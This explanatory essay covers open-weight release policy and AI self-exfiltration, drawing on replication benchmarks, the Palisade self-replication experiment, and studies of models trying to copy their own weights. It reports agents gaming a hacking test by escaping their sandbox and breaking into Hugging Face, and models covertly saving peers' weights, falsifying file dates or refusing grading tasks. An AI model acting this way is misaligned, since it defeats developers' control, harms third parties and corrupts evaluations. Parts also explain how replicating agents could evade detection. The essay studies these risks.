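Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, want developers to show credible evidence that the risks can be effectively mitigated before they release the weights of advanced models, because open-weight models have "no undo button". They accept that, as of July 2025, nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models. But they argue that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake, because the dangerous model would already be public by then.

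They propose stricter conditions for more capable models rather than a general ban, and some weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, a shorter article by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, also calls for safeguards that are harder to remove and stronger defences in areas such as power grids and DNA synthesis. It criticises OpenAI's reasoning before the release of gpt-oss, which relied partly on the finding that the model was not much more dangerous than existing ones. The article objects that OpenAI chose its own standard and compared the model with a baseline that keeps changing.

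MacCarthy argues more narrowly that a government that reviews closed models for safety should review open ones too. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt that version from the same testing. One objection is that people can easily remove an open model's safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning or distillation. This reply is weaker than the rest of his case, because a company can watch and refuse customers who fine-tune a model on its servers. A better answer is that a review can test what the model does after someone has altered it for misuse. Özcan and colleagues report that OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss, by fine-tuning the model to perform malicious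 tasks.

Supporters of open weights usually start from marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add to what already exists. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues asked people who warn of a danger to specify the threat, describe the existing risk and the defences against it, and then show the marginal risk. They examined research on misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found it insufficient to establish that risk.

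Buytaert, who founded the open-source website-building system Drupal, applies the idea to government bans. He would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than it is with closed models and other existing tools, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving the model to another country or distribution channel. By catastrophic he means mass casualties or something comparable, so ordinary fraud would not count.

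He concedes that irreversibility is the strongest argument for restriction. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had crossed his threshold, but he thought one eventually would. He also supports mandatory testing before release, so he disagrees with Özcan and colleagues mainly about models with inconclusive test results, which he would allow to be released and they would hold back.

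A rough calculation shows how irreversibility and marginal risk fit together. Suppose that a release has a benefit B, and that with probability p the model turns out to be dangerous and adds harm D to what people could already do. After discovering the danger, the developer can still prevent a fraction r of the harm. More testing would catch a fraction s of dangerous models, but the delay would cost a fraction c of the benefit. If we ignore the benefit lost when a test stops a release, the testing is worthwhile when

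s × p × (1 − r) × D > c × B

Suppose p is 1%, s is 0.5, c is 0.1, and the possible harm is 100 times the benefit, B. If a company can switch off a hosted model in time to prevent 90% of the harm (r = 0.9), the left side is 0.05B and the right side is 0.1B, so the delay isn't worthwhile. For an open model with r = 0, the left side is 0.5B, five times the right side, so the delay is worthwhile. But if the possible harm is only ten times the benefit, the left side falls to 0.05B again, and the delay isn't worthwhile even though nobody can recall the model.

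Irreversibility thus multiplies whatever marginal harm a model adds, so it can justify a burdensome restriction if the model adds a lot, but no restriction if it adds almost nothing. Nobody knows p or D for a new model with much confidence, and the two sides' default rules are different ways of acting without that knowledge.

D also depends on what a release is compared with. If a closed model can design an attack but usually refuses to, an open model that will do it adds more risk than a comparison of their abilities suggests. How much more depends on how easily people can trick the closed model into helping. MacCarthy reports that a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and that the model answered. This shows that the model's safeguards were gone, but showing a marginal risk would also require knowing whether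 the answer was correct and whether it helped more than a library would.

A rule based on marginal risk can end up allowing too much, because each release raises the baseline for the next. But a rule that demands proof of safety could let a strict regulator block almost anything, including the next model that a security team will need, because nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is safe in every use.

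Buytaert and MacCarthy's biggest factual disagreement is over Buytaert's second condition, that a ban must reduce the danger. MacCarthy quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who says a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. MacCarthy answers that people mostly get weights from hosts such as Hugging Face and run large models on American clouds, and that US law can reach both. He argues that a ban would drive a dangerous model underground, where ordinary users would avoid it. Experience with pirate film sites suggests he is partly right, since blocking many sites at once reduced piracy.

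But a ban imposed after publication comes too late to prevent the copies people already have, and if only one country imposes it, hosts elsewhere can still supply more. MacCarthy acknowledges the second problem and wants the United States to seek China's cooperation, partly by requiring safety tests for any model sold in the American market. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so without such an agreement an American rule could not prevent their release, and Buytaert's second condition would be hard to meet.

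## How an AI system could copy itself, and what tests have shown

Each person who spread LLaMA decided to copy a file and typed the commands to do it. An AI agent, which is a language model connected to a program that runs the commands it writes, can issue the same commands. In self-exfiltration, it would use them to copy its own weights.

To make a lasting copy of itself, an AI agent would have to reach its weights, move them out, obtain computers, start a working copy on them and keep it running. Researchers have tested some of these stages much more thoroughly than others.

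### Five stages

A model can run without access to the file that contains its weights. In replies to *But have the weights left the server*, a post on the forum LessWrong, several readers say they think AI companies use one machine to hold the weights and produce the model's text, another to keep track of the agent's task, and a third to run the commands the agent writes. With this setup, an agent that took complete control of the machine running its commands would still have no weights to copy.

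Moving the weights off a company's servers is difficult because of their size. The servers mostly send out text, which takes up very little space, so the company can limit their outgoing traffic without customers noticing. At one megabyte a second, copying out the 511 gigabytes of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would take about six days.

The copy then needs processors with enough memory. An agent could rent them, which takes money and an account, or break into someone else's machine. It would have to install the right software, load the weights and check that the model responds to prompts. After that, it would have to keep paying the rent or keep the machine's owner from noticing.

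Jan Leike's *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* lists several abilities that matter at particular stages. Skill at finding security flaws could help an agent reach the weights or take over a computer, and skill at persuasion could help it get an employee to move the file. The ability to replicate, also on the list, matters mainly once the weights are out, because even a closed model that excels at setting up copies can't use that skill while its weights stay on a server it can't reach.

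For an open-weight model, people have already completed the first two stages by publishing the file. An agent can download it like anyone else.

Tests usually report how often a single attempt succeeds, but an agent that fails unnoticed can try again. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, fails and alerts somebody with probability c, and otherwise fails without anyone noticing. If the agent continues until it succeeds or somebody stops it, its chance of eventual success is

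p/(p + c)

With p at 6% and c at 10%, the chance is 38%. If p rises to 33%, the chance rises to 77%. If c then rises to 50%, the chance falls to 40%. A low success rate is therefore not very reassuring where nobody is watching, and good monitoring can make up for a large increase in the agent's skill.

### From separate skills to a complete copy

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a set of tests called RepliBench in 2025. It covers four groups of skills: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of the system that holds them, installing a model on new computers, and keeping it running there. AISI wanted early warning of these skills because a replicating agent might be anything from a nuisance, such as a hard-to-remove spam bot, to a source of costly cyberattacks, and its spread might be especially hard to reverse.

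Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 types of task. This is a low threshold, since a model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts meets it (1 − 0.93^10 is about 0.52). AISI also scored each task separately, so the results could not show whether a model could do them all in a row.

AISI measured a rise in success on self-replication tasks from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Also in 2025, Pan and colleagues reported that an agent using Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small open-weight model, copied itself in 70% of trials. They had given the agent direct access to the target machine, so it didn't have to obtain one.

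In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, also had agents break into a machine before copying a model onto it. They then tested whether the copy could do the same to another machine.

### Palisade's experiment

Each of the main trials used two isolated environments on a server with powerful processors. The agent started in the one where the weights were stored. The other ran a web application in which the researchers had planted a single security flaw. The researchers prompted the agent to break into this second environment and install the model there, together with the program that makes it an agent, and then gave it no further help. They counted a trial as a success if the new copy answered requests.

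Qwen3.6-27B, which can run on one data-centre processor, succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts, or 33%. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains that these two are closed models with no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install the weights of the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. Their results are therefore evidence about obtaining a computer and starting a copy on it, but not about whether either model could obtain its own weights.

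The table gives the number of attempts that got as far as each step, leaving out those in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Attempts | Full control of the target | Weights copied | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
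| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

Anthropic released the three Claude models between May 2025 and February 2026. All three took over the target almost every time, so the rise from 6% to 81% came entirely from the later steps. Opus 4 usually failed to transfer the 119 gigabytes of weights. Opus 4.5 usually transferred them but couldn't get the copy to answer. The planted flaws were evidently too easy to exploit to show differences between strong models, while the routine work of moving a huge file and getting it to run was hard until recently.

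The samples are small. For 16 successes in 48 attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 47%, so the small Qwen model's tie with GPT-5.4 is weak evidence that the two are equally capable. Excluding refusals also raises some models' success rates considerably. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 trials and produced a working copy in only 15% of all 82. But whether a model refused depended partly on how the researchers described the task, and anyone who has an open-weight model can train it not to refuse.

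Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They saved the successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and gave them new targets with different flaws. The copies succeeded in 9% of attempts at the second step and 6% at the third, again without counting refusals. If an agent had one try at each step, the chance of completing all three would be 0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06, or about one in a thousand.

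Qwen3.6-27B completed such a chain on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave one prompt to the agent on the Canadian machine. It broke into the next machine, installed a copy of itself and passed on the prompt, and each copy repeated the process. The final copy was running in India after 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes a step, when the researchers ended the experiment. This was a single run, so it can't establish a success rate, and the researchers had fixed the route by giving each machine the address of the next. But it shows that an openly available model of modest size can carry out the whole sequence without help.

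In some trials, without anyone suggesting it, the agent worked out that the same model was on Hugging Face and downloaded it from there instead of transferring the weights from its own machine. Opus 4.6 did this most often. If a model is already public, an agent can copy it and skip that transfer, which is the part of self-exfiltration that a developer is best placed to prevent.

### How far the results carry over

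An agent outside the laboratory would have to find its own targets. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main obstacle, because a suitable machine must be reachable over the internet, have a flaw the agent can exploit, and have enough processor memory for the model. Few machines meet all three conditions. Smaller models would fit on more machines, and the growing number of companies that run their own AI hardware would also add potential targets.

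The targets were also much less protected than a real company's systems. They had no web application firewall or intrusion detection software, and they stored login details where real applications rarely do. In the formula above, the experiment measured p with c equal to zero.

Nobody has measured c for a replicating agent, and there are reasons to expect either a high or a low value. An administrator can see the very large transfer needed to copy a model and the expensive processors that the copy then keeps busy. But people at companies that work with AI move models every day. Air and colleagues also cite the security company Mandiant's finding that the median organisation took ten days to detect an intrusion. In that time, an agent that needs an hour for each copy could make many copies if it kept finding targets.

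In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts said they worried less about AI running wild than about criminals using agents to automate familiar kinds of hacking. The experiment supports this view for now, since the agents were following a person's instructions when they copied models, and a criminal could give the same instructions. The models and the agent programs for Qwen are public, and Air and colleagues estimate that a suitable processor for the 27-billion-parameter model costs one or two dollars an hour.

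### Whether a model would try

Self-exfiltration requires a model to try to copy itself without being told to. Several groups have looked for such attempts by putting models in situations that might provoke them, and Air and colleagues summarise the results.

- Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that the developer was going to replace them.
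- Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given the opportunity, it tried to take its weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.
- Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models control of a cluster of computers and put them under operational pressure. More than half of the models tried to replicate.

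These rates are high, but the researchers chose the situations because they thought a model might react to them. AISI reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though the models' ability had increased so much. Together, these findings suggest that current models can behave this way under particular conditions but rarely do so otherwise.

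Air and colleagues expect this to change as companies train models to work alone on longer tasks. An agent is more likely to finish a long task if nobody shuts it down and if it has more computers, so training that rewards finishing may also reward behaviour that keeps the agent running, even if the model does not value its own existence. This is still a prediction, and a developer can also train a model to stop when asked or when a task turns out to be impossible.

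Some companies have reduced the role of replication in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy once treated the ability to replicate as a trigger for stronger protections. In 2024 the company reduced it to a "checkpoint", and in 2026 it removed replication from the thresholds for those protections. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that no longer affects whether a model can be released. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy, by contrast, covers models copying themselves.

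A hacking test won't necessarily reveal whether a model can keep a copy of itself running, and Claude's results in Palisade's experiment show that the two skills can improve at different times. A company could still reasonably argue that replication by itself harms nobody and that hacking ability, which it tests separately, is the more direct danger.

### Staying online

In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, described a "rogue replication" threat model, which treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Such agents need electricity and processors for as long as they are active, while a file on a disconnected drive can last for years without either.

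This gives the authorities something to look for. A cloud company can close an account, a bank can block a payment, and the owner of a hijacked machine can switch it off. Cloud companies also know something about most customers who rent the servers that a large model needs.

But the authorities would have to do this for every copy. If the copies ran in separate groups, with different accounts in different countries, finding one group might reveal nothing about the others. Hacker networks organised this way have outlasted long police campaigns. Small models would also be hard to pick out. One rented processor running a 27-billion-parameter model looks much like a student's project, and cloud companies can't treat every student who rents one as a suspect.

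So a determined effort could probably keep replicating agents from gaining a large share of the world's computing power, but it might never remove all of them. If the remaining agents were as capable as Qwen3.6-27B, they would probably be an expensive nuisance, but the same number running a much stronger model could be dangerous.

An agent could also escape control while its weights stay where they are. In a "rogue deployment", agents run on their own without the knowledge of the people meant to be in charge, possibly on the developer's own computers. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed this risk inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment,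 according to the summary in its *Progress Report* (2026).

The qualifiers "plausibly" and "minimal" are important. The finding is that agents could have started a deployment, not that they did, and it doesn't imply that the deployment would have survived once somebody looked for it. A developer that discovers unauthorised agents on its own servers can stop them and still has the only copies of the weights, which puts it in a much better position than Meta was in after LLaMA leaked.

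One reply to *But have the weights left the server* describes how an agent could leave the developer's servers while its weights stayed there. The program that runs an agent is small, so it could move to an outside computer and use stolen login details to keep sending requests to the model. The developer could end this by cancelling the logins, but only if it noticed the misuse.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

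Agents running on OpenAI's models carried out the July 2026 break-in that Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2, while OpenAI was testing the models for hacking ability. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to exploit a particular software flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of them had never been solved by any of the company's models, and some of these may be impossible.

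OpenAI ran the agents in isolated environments without direct internet access and meant to keep them apart. The agents could still reach an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents that were stuck on their tasks found that they could use this service to leave each other messages and to get onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw.

Two METR staff members and a scientist from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counted roughly 1,200 agents on the improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The others used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available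 but ran in the test with fewer safeguards than customers get.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many had already worked out how to produce the required answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained them. They searched Hugging Face mainly for information about this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the break-in did not help them.

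Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they took passwords and keys for production systems, a limited amount of internal data, and four private code repositories. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, eleven days after the agents first reached the internet. By then, agents had also gained administrator control of a group of computers in OpenAI's own research network.

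None of these accounts describes an agent trying to copy its weights or to set up a lasting copy of itself. The incident is strong evidence about one of the five stages, obtaining computers, because Hugging Face's defences were real and nobody had planted the flaws. Palisade had made this stage artificially easy. An agent that can both break into a defended company and install a model there no longer seems far-fetched, provided it has weights to install.

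The incident is weaker evidence about whether a closed model could reach its own weights. OpenAI does not list model weights among the things the agents took or reached. The largest private file it mentions was 731 megabytes, less than 1% of the size of the Qwen model in Palisade's experiment. But OpenAI does not say outright that no weights left its systems, and Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how far the breach extended.

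*But have the weights left the server*, which appeared before the technical report, argues that OpenAI should have to show that no copy of the weights got out, however unlikely a leak seems. Some readers thought this unreasonable, since nothing suggested a breach of the weights and the agents' commands ran on different machines from the model. Others replied that a company that had failed for days to notice the agents' escape should not get the benefit of the doubt.

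The sceptical readers are probably right that the agents did not move a leading model's weights. Doing so would have required a far larger transfer than any OpenAI describes, from machines that companies guard closely for commercial reasons, and it would not have helped the agents cheat. An explicit denial from OpenAI, with evidence, would still be useful, because outsiders cannot examine its network logs and the agents' control of internal systems makes the separation between machines a less certain protection than it first appeared.

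As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an AI system copying its own weights out of its developer's control outside a test designed to see whether it would. The agents that broke into Hugging Face damaged real systems without anyone telling them to, but they exported other people's data rather than their own weights.

OpenAI had been monitoring the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of misbehaviour, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or testing.

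Afterwards OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted its weights, barred its researchers from using it and removed copies from the places where they had kept them. This was close to a successful recall, which OpenAI could attempt because, as far as anyone knows, all the copies were on its own systems. Even on its own systems, OpenAI missed a version at first. It had reported the whole family of models shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version that had been getting little use.

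## Cases between human copying and self-copying

The people who spread LLaMA both decided to make new copies and made them. In self-exfiltration, an AI system would do both. But one party can make the decision while another does the copying, which makes it less clear whether persuading or punishing people could stop the spread.

### Agents that copy published weights

To copy itself, an agent running on a closed model must first gain access to the weights and move them off guarded servers. Once the weights are published, it can download them or copy them from the machine it is already running on.

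An agent that has its model's weights also doesn't depend on the company that made the model. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes earlier replication tests, where one task was to write an agent that got its text from OpenAI's servers. Even if such an agent copied its program to a hundred machines, OpenAI could stop every copy by cancelling one account. In the paper's own test, the AI system moved all the parameters of a model stored on its machine, so the copy could keep working on a local network with no outside connection.

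A few human acts can therefore start copying that continues without further human help. In the four-country chain that Air and colleagues ran, Alibaba had published the model and the researchers typed one prompt, after which agents did all the copying. Presser's LLaMA download script would eventually have stopped working if he had lost interest in the model, but an agent that copies itself doesn't need its launcher to stay interested.

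Persuasion works best before publication, while the developer can still decide not to release the weights. After that, legal penalties can deter some people from launching a replicating agent. Suppose that 10,000 people hold a capable enough model and each has a one in a thousand chance of launching such an agent in a given year. At least one launch is then almost certain. If the threat of prison cut each person's chance by 90%, the expected number of launches would fall from ten to one, but the chance of at least one would still be 63%. That reduction is valuable if most launched agents soon stop replicating, but much less so if a single one can keep replicating.

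Arresting the person who launched the agents might not stop the ones already running, unless that person also controls the account that pays for their computers. If not, the authorities have to find the machines.

### Models that save other models

Companies use agents to manage files, so an agent may have access to another model's weights even if it can't access its own. In spring 2026, a team at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, led by the computer scientist Dawn Song, tested what agents do when their task would lead to another model's shutdown. The team called the resulting behaviour "peer preservation".

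*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes trials set at a fictional company called OpenBrain, where the model under test had to grade another model or manage the server that held that model's weights. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and three Chinese open-weight models (GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1). All seven protected their peers to a significant degree. Some inflated a peer's grades or switched off the mechanism that would shut the peer down.

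Two of the scenarios concerned copying, and *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a later replication, describes both. In one, the agent was helping to move files off a server that was about to close, but was instructed to move only those updated in 2025 or later. The peer's weights dated from 2024, so following the instructions meant losing them. In the other, the agent had to delete files to free up space, and the researchers checked whether it first put the peer's weights elsewhere.

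Gemini 3 Pro moved the weights in up to 97% of trials. In one case it copied the file and gave the copy a new date so that it would qualify for transfer. Changing the date is hard to explain as a mistake, though moving an old file might be one. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly instead. It refused tasks that would shut a peer down, called them unethical, and argued that the peer deserved an appeal.

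Google DeepMind researchers had reported a few weeks earlier that previous cases of models scheming to avoid their own shutdown came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Without that wording, the behaviour almost disappeared. Song told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such wording and never mentioned protecting a peer.

That answers the objection about wording but not the broader objection that the scenarios were staged. The models read documents describing their history with the peer, including a trust score out of ten, and then received a task that threatened that peer. A model trained on many stories could recognise the plot. The researchers list role-playing among the possible explanations, along with patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm picked up in safety training, and a real motive to preserve peers. They also ran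 the invented weight-moving scenarios in real software, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, which companies use to run agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro still moved the weights frequently.

The replication supports the direction of the results more than their size. It tested five of the models, with 50 trials for each combination of model, scenario and peer. In most scenarios, the models again protected peers with a better history more. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash with an unchanged setup, they couldn't reproduce their published figures either, perhaps because Google had altered the model. Any single percentage from these experiments, including the 97%, may therefore hold only for the model tested, at the time it was tested.

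The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. The four models tested protected the human about as much as the AI peer. This is evidence against the idea that models are loyal to other AIs, but the test involved grading, and the same comparison can't be made for copying weights because a human can't be saved that way.

In these trials the model decided to copy the weights and did the copying itself, using file permissions that people had given it. Persuading people would help little, because nobody at the company wants the copy to exist. Changing what people allow works much better. A company can let an agent read weight files without letting it move them, or require an employee to approve each transfer, and a regulator could punish companies that do neither. The saved weights went to another server, apparently also the company's,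 where they would do nothing until someone or something ran them. A developer that checked its servers could find and delete them.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

People have also tried to preserve a model because of how it behaved towards them. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it for paying users within days after users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. When OpenAI (2026) announced the model's final retirement in January 2026, it said that some of these users had wanted more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

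OpenAI did not reverse the second removal, on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). If ChatGPT had 190 million daily users, one estimate from 2025, then 0.1% would be 190,000 people.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from nine days of the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. Lai also found that users objected to having the choice taken from them, an objection they might have made about any product they paid for. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general.

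Far more of the campaign's posts asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available than asked for its weights. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, of which 27,560 made a specific demand. About 42% of those asked for access to GPT-4o, while 976 (3.5%) asked for long-term preservation or independent use, a category that includes publishing the weights. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts and had not yet checked its sorting of demands against human judgement, but the gap is too wide for ordinary sorting errors to explain.

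People still wanted the weights. The #keep4o community called for the text-only weights in a press release, and a petition for their release had 1,234 signatures the day after the retirement. Its organiser, Damore, pointed out in *Open Source GPT-4o Petition* (2026) that Elon Musk's company xAI had published the weights of its Grok-1 model in 2024. In October 2026, when OpenAI was about to withdraw the oldest version still available to software developers, a campaigner called BlueBeba proposed an "archival" release. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that BlueBeba wanted only the finished model, without the training data or methods, and compared this to keeping a dish without asking for the recipe.

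OpenAI decides whether to publish GPT-4o's weights, and people would do any copying that followed, so people can try to prevent or encourage it through ordinary persuasion. Persuasion led OpenAI to bring the model back in 2025 but failed in 2026. OpenAI withdrew a bad version of GPT-4o in April 2025, but it could no longer do so if it published the weights.

Some users built their own substitutes for GPT-4o instead of waiting for OpenAI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported on them shortly before the model's retirement, in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. An update to the petition, *999*, promised guides to running "emotionally attuned" assistants locally. These substitutes imitate GPT-4o's manner using other models and contain none of its weights, so OpenAI has no file to protect or take down.

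### Personas that users pass on

A chatbot's manner can also spread as text. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez described a type of persona that had appeared in many people's ChatGPT conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. It claimed to have awakened, wrote at length about spirals and recursion, and often became the user's friend or romantic partner. Lopez went through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand and found almost no cases before January 2025, then a surge that April.

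Users spread these personas through prompts called "seeds" and longer files called "spores". A seed brings out a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot. A spore describes one particular persona so that the user can continue it in a new conversation or with another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o, and about half produced roughly this kind of persona. Many users also posted manifestos intended for the training data of future models. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* quotes a user who joked that "we are being used as copy and paste bots", and estimates that about 30% of cases led to a project of some kind.

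These personas spread as a few pages of writing that need a model to run on, which made them easier to interrupt than a leaked file. Lopez reports that cases fell off noticeably in August 2025, which she attributes to OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o. Moderators deleted the posts, and some users gave up after catching the persona in a blatant lie. Each new copy needed a person to paste it somewhere, so talking people out of it worked. But a spore saved on a user's computer can still be used with an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw.

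### Attachment or recruitment

Neither the campaign nor the personas show that a model was trying to survive. People also campaign for discontinued cars and cancelled television series, which have no aims. If a company trains a chatbot to be warm, users may fight its retirement whether or not anything in the model favours that result. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of successive GPT models, cites a researcher who regards this attachment as a safety concern in itself. That may well be right, but attachment isn't recruitment, which requires the model's output to be directed at getting people to preserve or copy it.

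The best-known evidence for recruitment is a remark from August 2025 by an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", reproduced on timkellogg.me (2025). Roon had received many messages asking for GPT-4o's return and thought GPT-4o had clearly written a lot of them. This is weak evidence, because people who used GPT-4o to write their other messages would naturally use it for these too. Recruitment depends on who first suggested writing to OpenAI, which the messages don't show.

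Lopez has somewhat better evidence. She reports that the chatbot often seemed to suggest moving its persona to another company's model, and that people with very different interests ended up posting about the same themes. Some cases looked to her like the deliberate work of an agent. But she found few complete transcripts, so it is usually impossible to tell what the user had asked for, and millions of conversations with one model could produce the same themes without any purpose behind them. Lopez thinks it most likely that the pattern is mostly emergent, with some personas becoming common because they happen to lead users to spread them.

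A commenter on Lopez's post objected that comparing personas to parasites leaves out the users' reasons. Someone who believes a chatbot is a sentient being in trouble will try to help it, and that belief explains the copying better than any property of the text. Lopez replied that a parasite's host can be willing, and that the personas also encouraged users to feel important. The commenter's point matters more for anyone trying to stop the spread, because they can argue against a mistaken belief.

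An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could tell a model, in otherwise identical conversations, that its developer was about to retire either that model or a different one, and count how often it suggested a petition or a backup without being asked. If it did so much more often when told of its own retirement, that would be evidence of recruitment. Nobody seems to have published such a test on GPT-4o.

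The closest laboratory work uses AI agents in place of human users. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had six agents work on a shared programming project and gave one of them instructions to spread a belief, such as devotion to whales or the supremacy of AI over humans. They had first improved these instructions by having a language model rewrite them over many rounds and keeping the versions that spread best. They counted an agent as converted if it ended up advocating the belief in its own memory files. Harmless beliefs spread more easily than harmful ones, but the AI-supremacy message still spread among agents using DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

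The successful instructions kept drifting towards talk of consciousness, persistence, resonance and mirrors, whatever belief they were meant to spread. This resembles the language of Lopez's personas and supports her view that selection for spreading can produce such a style even if the model doesn't want to survive. However, the model that rewrote the instructions knew that the aim was to spread a belief and may have drawn on writing about cases like those Lopez described, so this is not a clean test.

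There are no users to persuade when agents pass the messages, but people still write the agents' instructions. When Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short warning about self-spreading ideas to those instructions, the agents became almost completely immune to such ideas.

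## What changes when the system does the copying

Every model known to have spread beyond its developer's control did so because people copied it. This suggests that weights can be beyond recall without any help from the model:

1. Stopping the source fails if existing copies can produce new ones.
2. People who hold weights do copy them.
3. Nobody can make every holder delete the weights.
4. A widely held file is therefore unrecallable, even if no AI system ever copies itself.

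The argument works for a popular model. Most published models are not popular, and for them the premises are much weaker.

### How far the argument holds

Once the source closes, the number of copies falls if holders delete the weights faster than they pass them on, as in the birth–death model. But a recall has to reach the copies that already exist, so it can fail even if nobody makes another. Further copying matters mainly after a partial recall, when a few remaining holders can supply everyone who wants the weights again.

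People mostly copy weights from a host rather than from each other. In September 2026, Pirate Face showed 7.3 million downloads for Qwen3.8-27B and seven seeders. If Hugging Face removed the model, more people who have it would probably start sharing it, as people did with LLaMA. But most models on the site are obscure, and an obscure model might have no one willing to share it.

A recall is more likely to get every copy of a model deleted when there are fewer holders. If each holder independently has a 99% chance of complying, a recall from ten holders has a 90% chance of complete success, one from 100 has a 37% chance, and one from 1,000 has almost none. Holders are also easier to identify when there are few of them.

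The conclusion is therefore right about widely held files, as long as "unrecallable" means only that nobody can deliberately remove every copy. Such a file may still disappear through neglect. Self-copying would make the most difference to models the argument doesn't cover: closed models, which only their developers hold, and obscure ones, which few people bother to copy. An agent's model doesn't have to be popular for the agent to copy it.

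### Replicators that need help

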